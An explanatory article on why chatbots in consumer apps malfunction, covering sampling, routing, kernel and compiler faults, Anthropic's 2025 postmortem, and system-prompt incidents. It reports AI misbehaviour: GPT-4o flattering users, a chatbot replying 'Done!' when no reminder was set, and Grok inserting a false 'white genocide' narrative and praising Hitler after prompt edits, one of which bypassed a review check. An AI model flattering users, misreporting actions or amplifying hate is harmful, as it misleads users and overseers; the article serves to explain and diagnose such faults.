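# Glitches in chatbots built into consumer apps: causes, detection and rollback

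## How a chatbot inside an app produces a reply, and what counts as a glitch

A chatbot in a consumer app is a program that answers written or spoken messages, either as a feature of a messaging service or social network or as an assistant app of its own. Most current chatbots use a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Other programs choose which model will answer, gather the text it works from, check its output and display the reply. Any of these programs can fail even when the model works correctly.

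Up to three kinds of company are involved in this chain. An app company owns the product that people use, a model supplier trains the model, and a cloud host owns the machines it runs on. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the app. CNN reported in 2023 that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had built its chatbot My AI on OpenAI's technology. Snap therefore had to answer to its users for a model it had not trained. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot for users, whether or not it trained the model.

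### One message, step by step

Suppose someone types "Remind me to call Grandma at 6 tomorrow" to the chatbot in a messaging app. The request and the probabilities below are invented, but the steps are typical.

The app company's code picks up the message, attaches the user's account, language and time zone, and sends everything to a server. The company controls this whole step and can change the code with an ordinary software update, or use a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users without new software. If the time zone is wrong, the reminder will go off at the wrong time even if the model works correctly.

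The request then goes to the router, the software that determines where to send it, including which model to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with the model that August, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit wording such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the routing could change while the language models stayed the same. A request for a reminder would presumably have gone to the fast model.

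The router must also pick a server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this step in unusual detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips and offers them through its own programming interface and two cloud hosts, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It keeps separate pools of servers for ordinary and very long inputs. Its routing is "sticky", so follow-up messages tend to go to the server that took the first one. Routing rules are settings and code, so the supplier or host can correct them without retraining the language model. A correction may still arrive in stages. Anthropic finished rolling out one routing fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September 2025, and to Bedrock two days later.

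The model retains nothing about the user between requests. It bases each reply only on what it learned in training and on the context, which is the text it processes before replying. For the reminder, the context might begin with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. These could ask for short, friendly answers and describe a reminder function. The date, a saved note that the user finishes work at five, the last few messages and the request itself might follow. If the chatbot can search, the software also adds the text it has retrieved. The app company usually writes the system prompt and decides what else the context includes, though a supplier may add its own instructions.

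Changing the context is the quickest way to alter how a chatbot behaves, because it needs no training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to the model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

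The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the context, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. If the reply so far is "I'll remind you tomorrow at 6", the model might give "pm" a probability of 0.93, "am" 0.04 and a full stop 0.02, with the remaining 0.01 spread over thousands of other tokens. These probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. Only someone who holds the weights, normally the supplier, can retrain them, but an operator can often switch to another existing version.

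A chatbot's reply depends on the model's weights and on the serving stack (the hardware and software that run a trained model and deliver its replies), which does the arithmetic. In August 2025, a server misconfiguration at Anthropic occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The supplier or host can repair this kind of fault without changing the weights.

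Sampling turns the probabilities into text. The software picks the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, usually after discarding the least likely ones. Anthropic keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, only the three candidates in the example would remain. The chance of "am" would then be 0.04 divided by 0.99, or about 4%. Roughly one user in 25 would therefore get a reminder for six in the morning, even though every part of the system was working. The chosen token joins the context and the computation starts again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The supplier sets the sampling rules and often lets its customers adjust them within limits, again without retraining.

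Many operators then pass the text through a separate output filter, which blocks or replaces forbidden content. The filter may be a list of words or a smaller model that scores how dangerous the text is. The supplier may run one filter and the app company another, and each can change its own threshold in minutes. A reminder to call Grandma should pass any of these filters, but a reminder to take a double dose of painkillers might not, and the operator has to decide beforehand whether it should.

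Finally, the app displays the reply or acts on it. To set a reminder, the model produces a sentence for the user and a short structured request that names the function and the values (18:00 tomorrow, "call Grandma"), and the app's code carries out the request. The sentence may not match the action, so the user may see "Done!" when no reminder exists. The app company decides which functions the chatbot can use and with what permissions, and it can withdraw a function without asking the supplier.

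### What counts as a glitch

Companies and journalists use the word "glitch" loosely. A workable definition is an output or action of a live chatbot that arises in ordinary use and that its operator did not intend and would remove. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so it can be applied when the first complaints come in, before anyone knows the cause.

A hallucination, which is fluent but false text, is hard to classify under the definition, because no operator wants false answers and every operator would remove them if it could. Whether it counts as a glitch depends on what the operator knowingly accepted. Language models produce some false statements even when everything runs as designed, and an operator that releases one accepts a certain rate of them. If the chatbot occasionally invents a birthday for Grandma, that is a known limit of the technology, but if a change to the memory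 system makes it do so for every tenth user, that is a glitch, even though the individual false sentences may look exactly the same.

Jailbreaks, outages and unpopular design choices are easier to distinguish from glitches. In a jailbreak, a user deliberately defeats the chatbot's rules, for instance with a prompt that disguises a forbidden request, so the clause about ordinary use excludes it. In an outage, the chatbot doesn't reply at all. Companies do not always use the term this way. Snap told CNN of a "temporary outage" after My AI stopped answering in August 2023, but the chatbot had also posted a Story, a short video visible to other users, which is not an outage. An unpopular design choice is intentional, though the operator may later reverse it if users object.

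Two cases from 2025 are hard to classify under this definition. One is the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI built the update on purpose and tested it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Although OpenAI chose to release the update despite this warning, it had not set out to produce a chatbot that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and it began to withdraw the model three days after completing the release. The behaviour was therefore a glitch under the definition, even though no server had failed and some users were pleased.

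The case also exposes a weakness in judging glitches by intent, which is that outsiders depend largely on the operator's word, given afterwards, when it is convenient to deny intent. Documents written before the incident are better evidence. OpenAI had already published the Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. This makes its claim of accident easier to believe. Outsiders have much less evidence when an operator has never written down what it wants.

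The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is harder to classify. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a public log of AI news, reproduced a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered several complaints. Altman said that the "autoswitcher", the component that chose between models, had broken for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", which was plainly a glitch. He also agreed to let paying users keep GPT-4o, whose removal had been an unpopular but deliberate decision. Finally, he promised changes to the "decision boundary", which determined which model handled a request. The definition doesn't settle whether the original boundary was a glitch, because OpenAI had set it deliberately but presumably hadn't wanted the poor answers that resulted when it was in the wrong place.

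Users could see that the chatbot had got worse, but could not easily tell why. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described the router as central to users' anger, and *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI would change the interface to make clearer which model had produced a given response. Without that information, a user cannot know whether a weak answer comes from a weak model, a broken router or bad luck in sampling.

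### Why ordinary software habits fit badly

Programmers usually test software by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with the one correct result. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is broken, and it will give the same wrong answer tomorrow. This method works well for the parts of a chatbot that behave like a calculator, such as the code that stores the reminder, but poorly for the text of its replies.

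Because of sampling, the same message can produce different replies, so one good reply is weak evidence that the chatbot works. If a fault randomly affects one reply in a thousand, an engineer who repeats the test prompt 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the fault occurs as often on the test machine as it does for the public. In 2025 Anthropic had a fault that appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

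There is also no single correct reply to compare with. "Will do, 6 pm tomorrow" and "I've set a reminder for 18:00" are both fine, but a test that checked for the exact wording of one would fail the other. The operator has to have human raters or another model judge quality, and those judgements vary too.

A real fault can therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in replies. People complain about chatbots every day, sometimes because they asked an unclear question or got an unlucky sample. By Anthropic's own account, the first of its faults of summer 2025 began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. The company had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only when they had grown more frequent by late August. That case concerned a general assistant and a coding tool. Faults in a social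 app's chatbot are also hard to detect, perhaps more so, because casual chat gives users fewer clear failures to report than code that will not run.

### What a small fault rate means at this scale

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI's largest rivals report similar numbers, but for monthly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cites a billion for Google's Gemini app in August 2026 and more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025.

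The number of replies a day has to be an assumption. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken* reports that 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, or about 3.6 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* relays a higher 2025 count of over 3 billion a day, which would scale to about 5 billion. Both estimates may be low for 2026, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use the chatbot more often over time.

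At a round 4 billion replies a day, a fault in 0.1% of them spoils 4 million replies a day, or about 46 every second. If the fault occurred at random, a person who sends 3.6 messages a day would see it about once in nine months and would probably ignore it. Sticky routing can instead give a few users one bad reply after another while everyone else sees nothing wrong.

What those users see depends on the layer at fault.

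| Layer | Who usually controls it | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| App input | App company | Wrong account, conversation or time zone attached to the message |
| Router | Supplier, host or app company | A weak model or an unsuitable server for the request |
| Context | App company, sometimes the supplier | Bad instructions, missing or stale memory, another person's data |
| Model weights | Supplier | A change of tone or judgement across many conversations, such as flattery |
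| Serving stack and sampling | Supplier or host | Stray characters, word salad, broken code |
| Output filter | Supplier, app company or both | Harmless text blocked, harmful text let through |
| Display and actions | App company | A false "Done!", a post or message that nobody asked for |

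## Faults in the servers that generate the text

A well-trained model still produces nonsense if the servers miscalculate when choosing a token from its output. Replies can also get worse because the software sends a request to an unsuitable server or model. Several of the faults below began with a change engineers made to speed up the service or spread its load.

### From scores to a token

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a plain number that may be positive or negative. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

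pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential function makes every value positive and turns a difference between two scores into a ratio between two probabilities. With T = 1, a token whose score is 2.89 higher than another's is 18 times as likely.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and, at T = 1, the model assigns these made-up probabilities: 0.90 to "Paris", 0.05 to "Lyon", 0.03 to "Marseille" and 0.02 to "Nice". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Paris" to 0.995, and raising it to 2 lowers "Paris" to 0.64. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, so "temperature zero" in practice means the software always picks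 the top token.

A real vocabulary also has many tokens that make no sense in a given place, and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely. If 100,000 such tokens evenly share a total probability of 0.001, one of them comes up about once in 1,000 tokens at T = 1 but about once in 50 at T = 1.2. A small change in the setting can therefore ruin a long text. A user of an AI plugin for the website software WordPress, who posts as allanmartel, reported that xAI's model Grok 4.5 wrote normally for several paragraphs and then produced fragments of English mixed with Thai, Hebrew, Korean and Japanese. The plugin's author suspected the temperature, which was set to 1.2. After the user set it back to 1, the problem seemed to be gone. This is one user's experience, without a controlled test, but it is consistent with the calculation above.

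To limit this danger, the software usually discards the least probable tokens before it draws one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, the method that Anthropic uses, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the software then divides each remaining probability by their sum so that they add up to 1. With k = 2, only "Paris" and "Lyon" remain, at 0.947 and 0.053. With p = 0.97, "Marseille" remains as well, because the first two add up to only 0.95. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps few when one token is much more probable than the rest and many when the probabilities are spread out.

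The final division can hide a serious error. If a bug drops "Paris" from the list, the probabilities of the other three tokens add up to 0.10, and dividing by 0.10 gives "Lyon" 0.50, "Marseille" 0.30 and "Nice" 0.20. These are valid probabilities, so no program crashes and no error message appears. The chatbot always names the wrong city, and half the time it names Lyon, although the model had computed the right answer.

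Even a rare fault of this kind affects many replies, because each reply consists of many tokens. If a fault hits 1 token in 1,000, independently each time, a 400-token reply has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing at least one faulty token. The chance is about 2% for a 20-token chat message and 86% for 2,000 tokens of program code. People who use a chatbot for long answers or coding will therefore tend to notice the same fault much earlier than people who exchange short messages with it.

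A faulty token becomes part of the context, so everything the model generates afterward depends on it. The reply may still be fine if the token is a harmless synonym or the model continues sensibly after it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes a bug in constrained sampling, a rule that lets through only tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model then sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. In the team's example, an English explanation of some program code continues in Korean. The team estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

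### Replies that turn into gibberish

The best-known fault of this type affected ChatGPT on the night of 20–21 February 2024. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* collected users' posts from Reddit and X. Replies began normally, then turned into a mix of English, Spanish and invented words, with the occasional emoji. Some repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. One user filmed ChatGPT writing a long, manic essay in reply to a simple question, and another wrote that the fault also affected ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies.

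OpenAI's status page entry for the incident, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), gives times that appear to be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), five hours ahead of New York. OpenAI announced at 23:40 on 20 February that it was investigating reports of unexpected responses. Seven minutes later it wrote that it had identified the issue and was fixing it, and at 00:59 it was still monitoring the situation. In an update timed 07:14, it declared ChatGPT to be operating normally. The exact end of the incident is uncertain. Gizmodo gives the same start but puts the end at 11:14 a.m. New York time, nine hours after that update. Complaints were still arriving in the early morning, though Gizmodo's own reporter had no trouble with ChatGPT on Wednesday morning.

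OpenAI posted the explanation at 01:02 on 22 February and also put it on a separate page (OpenAI, 2024). An "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug, and as a result "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations".

Inference means using a trained model. It relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical step, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. These kernels run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Producing a single token takes a long series of kernels, each working on the results of the last. Engineers often write several versions of a kernel to suit different chips, numbers of chips or input sizes. A new, faster version can therefore work correctly on the machines where engineers tried it and give wrong results on others.

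OpenAI's explanation for laypeople is less clear than its technical one. It wrote that a model's language consists of numbers that map to tokens, and that the model had chosen "slightly wrong numbers". Taken literally, this means that the software picked a nearby entry in the numbered list of tokens, which would usually be an unrelated word because the numbering has little to do with meaning. Alternatively, the kernels may have computed wrong probabilities, from which the software then drew tokens in the normal way. Gizmodo understood the passage this way. Either error would produce incoherent text. Either could also explain why replies started well, since the first bad tokens would distort the model's later predictions. OpenAI did not say what the optimisation was, which GPU configurations were at fault or how many people had received the faulty replies.

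Users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok, described much the same symptom in August 2026. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* cites a TechCrunch report about a user who asked for a PDF and got text beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user typed "balls" and received "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Somebody else found that the source links in Grok's replies led to sites about reinforcement learning research.

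It is fairly hard to establish who was affected. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the earliest reports to Wednesday 19 August and found no similar ones from Grok inside the social network X. TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* dates the first complaints to the start of that week and says the fault seemed to occur only on the website, since the mobile apps were working normally. If both are right about where the fault occurred, it did not affect the version of Grok built into X. But this conclusion rests on what users happened to post, and xAI published no figures that could confirm it.

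TechCrunch reported on the complaints on 20 August but could not reproduce the fault in its tests. That is weak evidence of how common the fault was, because a short test easily misses a rare fault, and if only some servers were faulty, a tester might never have reached one. Reloading the page or opening a new conversation helped most people, according to TecnoAndroid, but The American Bazaar mentions users who still got gibberish after refreshing. The reports died out on Friday 21 August.

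The only explanation from xAI's side came from the Grok account on X, which called the text "a rare temporary generation glitch" and added that the official status page showed no incidents. The American Bazaar treats this as a company statement, but TecnoAndroid attributes it to the bot, and Gizmodo compares asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to asking a dog to do maths. A language model has no access to its servers' logs unless somebody puts them into its context, so the bot's reply is not evidence about the cause, even if it happens to be correct. The company itself did not give a cause, the number of users affected or the faulty component.

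Everything else about the cause is a guess. TecnoAndroid suggests that a coding or calculation error disrupted the prediction of the next word, which is possible, but the only evidence is the resemblance to earlier incidents. The temperature may also have been set too high, given what the WordPress user experienced with a different Grok model. However, the symptoms do not fully match, since the Grok Lite examples consist of common English words in no grammatical order, while the plugin's output switched to foreign scripts mid-word.

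### Three faults at once at Anthropic

Users recognise gibberish at once. Most of what went wrong at Anthropic in August and September 2025 was harder to see, because the replies were often merely somewhat worse than usual. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such faults by any operator discussed here. Three separate faults overlapped:

| Fault | Start | Models | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
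| Requests sent to servers for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete by 16 September on Anthropic's platform and Vertex AI, by 18 September on Bedrock |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Approximate top-k error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 possible | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5, on 12 September for Opus 3, and as a precaution for Sonnet 4 |

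The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 take inputs of up to a million tokens and had configured some servers for these long inputs. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones.

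The problem was much rarer on the cloud hosts. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An app company using Claude through Vertex AI would probably have noticed nothing while users of Anthropic's own app were complaining.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is much more than 0.8% because one person can send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the chances were not independent, because sticky routing concentrated the bad answers on some users, whose complaints then contradicted what others experienced.

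The second fault corrupted the probabilities themselves, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the servers that run Claude on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for machine learning. The error came from a speed optimisation. It affected Anthropic's own service but not the cloud hosts. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September, then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

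A test for foreign characters can catch the symptom but doesn't identify the cause, because different bugs can make text change language halfway through an answer. The bug Tibo describes in Codex, for example, was in the rule that restricts which tokens the software may choose. The test also misses a wrong token that is an ordinary English word.

The third fault had the longest history. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. This is the "Paris" error described above. Its engineers added a workaround, code that avoids a problem without removing the cause.

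The cause was inconsistent rounding. Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively with more precise 32-bit numbers, so a default setting lets the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two operations that should have ranked the tokens identically could rank them differently. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.4500 and 0.4495 would tie in bf16, where both round to the same value, but not in 32 bits. When the operations ranked different tokens first, the top token was sometimes dropped altogether.

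In late August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code to fix the cause of a problem it had worked around in December. (The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August.) The engineers believed the rewrite had removed the cause, so they also removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, this one in the compiler.

This bug affected an operation called approximate top-k. Claude's larger models run across tens of chips or more, and sorting the whole vocabulary by probability takes time because data must move between them. Approximate top-k finds the most probable tokens faster, but it may make mistakes among the least likely of those, where they barely matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. The results also changed with apparently irrelevant details, such as which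 operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic first saw the effect in Haiku 3.5. It later noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug and rolled that model back too. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, even after extensive investigation, but rolled back the code anyway. It then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which no longer slowed generation as much as it once had, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. Anthropic also worked with the compiler's engineers to fix the bug itself. The exact version may include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

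The workaround should have been a useful safeguard. If Anthropic had changed the sampling code first and removed the workaround some weeks later, engineers could have traced the hidden bug directly from the second step. The company probably could not have known this in August, because its engineers thought the problem the workaround patched no longer existed.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the faults took so long to find. Its usual checks were benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a canary release to a small group. These missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a reply contains one wrong token but still reaches the correct result, a benchmark that scores only the final answer doesn't detect the error, though a user who reads the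 whole reply sees it.

Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to investigate. They restrict when engineers can look at conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. "Thumbs down" ratings and bug reports from users were therefore especially helpful.

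The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different models and platforms, so the complaints did not point to any single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the change to load balancing, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because it regarded the change as routine. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose results vary so much from run to run that they can hide a real decline. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. A check on a separate test machine could not have found the routing error, because the request would never have passed through the faulty router.

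Some users had evidently suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. The company denies this and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check that denial, but the technical account is more convincing than a denial alone because it contains details that others could contradict, including a compiler bug that Anthropic reproduced in a small program and showed to the engineers who had developed the algorithm. It also includes facts that reflect badly on the company, such as the missed connection on 29 August.

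### A router that fails to pick the right model

Anthropic's misdirected requests still reached the model the user had chosen, but ChatGPT's router can send a question to a different model. The router stopped working for part of 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.

The evidence is a few lines by Sam Altman in the post that Willison reproduced. Altman wrote on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from then on. According to Axios, he addressed the complaints on X and in a question session on Reddit. He did not say why the router had failed, for exactly how long, or how many users had received worse answers. He mentioned that traffic from outside developers had about doubled within 24 hours and that the release was taking longer than planned, but did not name either as the cause.

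Altman did not say where requests went while the router was down. Most likely, the fast model answered difficult questions meant for the slower reasoning model, because that would make GPT-5 seem worse without producing a visible error. The answers would still have been fluent, so users would have recognised the fault only if they knew how good the answers could have been. This explanation is inferred from the symptom, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

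The failure came at an especially bad time because people were forming their first opinion of GPT-5. With no earlier version of it to compare, a user who got a poor answer could reasonably conclude that the new model was poor. Altman promised to show which model had answered and to make it easier to switch on the slower reasoning by hand, so that users could correct the choice themselves in a future failure.

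OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5 said the company wanted to replace the router in the near future by combining the models' abilities in a single model. Many users lost automatic switching before that happened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, even for complicated questions. If the router's failure in August did send hard questions to the fast model, the same behaviour was now policy for these users rather than a glitch.

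## Faults in the instructions, context and filters around the model

In December 2025 OpenAI changed which model its free users got by altering a default, without retraining anything. An edit to the system prompt can have an even wider effect, because the prompt is part of the context in every conversation and a new line can affect the next reply to every user. The new line also affects requests its writer never considered. If an operator adds "Keep answers under 20 words" to shorten reminder confirmations, the chatbot may also give a similarly short answer to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together.

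Training a model is expensive and ends in a formal release, whereas a prompt edit is a few lines of readable English that the operator can undo immediately. Prompt edits therefore reach the public faster than new models, and operators probably test them less.

### Side effects of a new instruction

A new instruction has to work alongside many others. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies and found that those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Of the 407 prompts, 286 included instructions to be brief and to be thorough, and 85 included instructions to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These pairs don't have to conflict, since one instruction may apply to small talk and the other to research. But if both apply to the same request, there is no fixed rule for choosing between them, and the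 outcome depends on the model's training and the rest of the context.

Most of these texts are leaks or reconstructions, so the counts are rough. Anthropic, however, publishes some of its system prompts with dates. Across 12 releases of the prompt for its Sonnet models, it added or removed an average of about 1,300 words per release.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested what happens when someone adds sensible-looking general rules to an existing prompt. He used two small open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with the temperature at zero, and gave them 30 cases in each of three tasks. A case passed only if the reply met every requirement. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

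| Task | Passed with the original prompt | Passed with general rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Extract data in a strict format | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Answer from supplied text, with citations | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Follow instructions on format and refusals | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| All tasks together | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

The new rules greatly improved data extraction but ruined most of the answers with citations, so an operator who looked only at the total would conclude that they had done almost nothing. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) proposes separately counting the answers that each revision repairs and those it breaks, instead of comparing averages.

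The same rules raised Llama 3's score on the citation task from 19 to 22, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another. Commey also tried an addition he had worded to avoid conflict with the tasks, but it still lowered both models' citation scores, to 21 for Qwen 2.5 and 16 for Llama 3. The experiment was small, however. Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, ran each case only once, and checked for citation marks and expected words rather than whether the answers were true. Large commercial models may react less strongly.

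Models may also react too little to a change in instructions. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models altered versions of programming tasks. When they changed a single word, such as "all" or "any", in a way that changed the task's meaning, only 54% of the solutions changed accordingly. These were user tasks rather than standing instructions, but the result suggests that an operator cannot predict an edit's effect from its size. An added sentence may fail to fix the intended problem, or it may alter thousands of unrelated conversations.

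### An unauthorised edit to Grok

Grok replies publicly when tagged on X, so the effects of a bad instruction are quickly visible. On 14 May 2025, it began answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer about South Africa that didn't mention baseball. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that Grok also brought up the claim under a video of a cat drinking water and in reply to a question about SpongeBob SquarePants.

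Grok's replies pointed to a fault in the context, because they were fluent but kept returning to one topic, whatever the user had asked. A fault in sampling or in the kernels would have produced incoherent text. xAI confirmed the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated internal policy. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended after a few hours.

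xAI did not name the person or publish the altered text. Grok itself produced a version of it, in which the instruction was to treat the narrative as real and bring it into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly calls the chatbot an unreliable reporter. A model does have its system prompt in its context, unlike its server logs, so it can sometimes repeat the prompt correctly, but it can also invent one that fits the user's question.

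xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that anyone could comment on changes. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed. xAI had already required a review, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

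A similar edit had come to light earlier, in February 2025, when users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at the company, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The employee in February clearly intended the effect, and whoever edited the prompt in May probably did too. Both cases still count as glitches if the operator is the company rather than the person who made the edit, but the public has only xAI's word that the company had not wanted these answers.

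### Old instructions return

Two months later, a code update changed Grok's instructions again. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's account in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that prepares the input for Grok on X. The update unexpectedly added instructions that the company had retired but not deleted. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update.

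In the meantime, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Fourteen senators and two House members wrote in a U.S. Senate *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Czopek describes an exchange that began when a troll account posted about the children who had died in floods at a Texas summer camp. Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about the account's Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

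Most of the retired instructions look harmless on their own, such as those to mention news related to a post, give no links and reply in the language of the post. xAI removed lines one at a time, tested the results and named three as responsible. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its reply. The third instructed it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

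The line about tone shows how an instruction can interact with text the operator doesn't control. When a user tags Grok, the software adds the surrounding posts to the context. Reflecting their tone produces a friendly reply under a post about gardening, but makes a hateful reply more likely under three hateful posts. Grok's reply then joins the thread, so the next person who tags it there may supply four hateful posts instead of three. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread and prioritize matching earlier posts over refusing.

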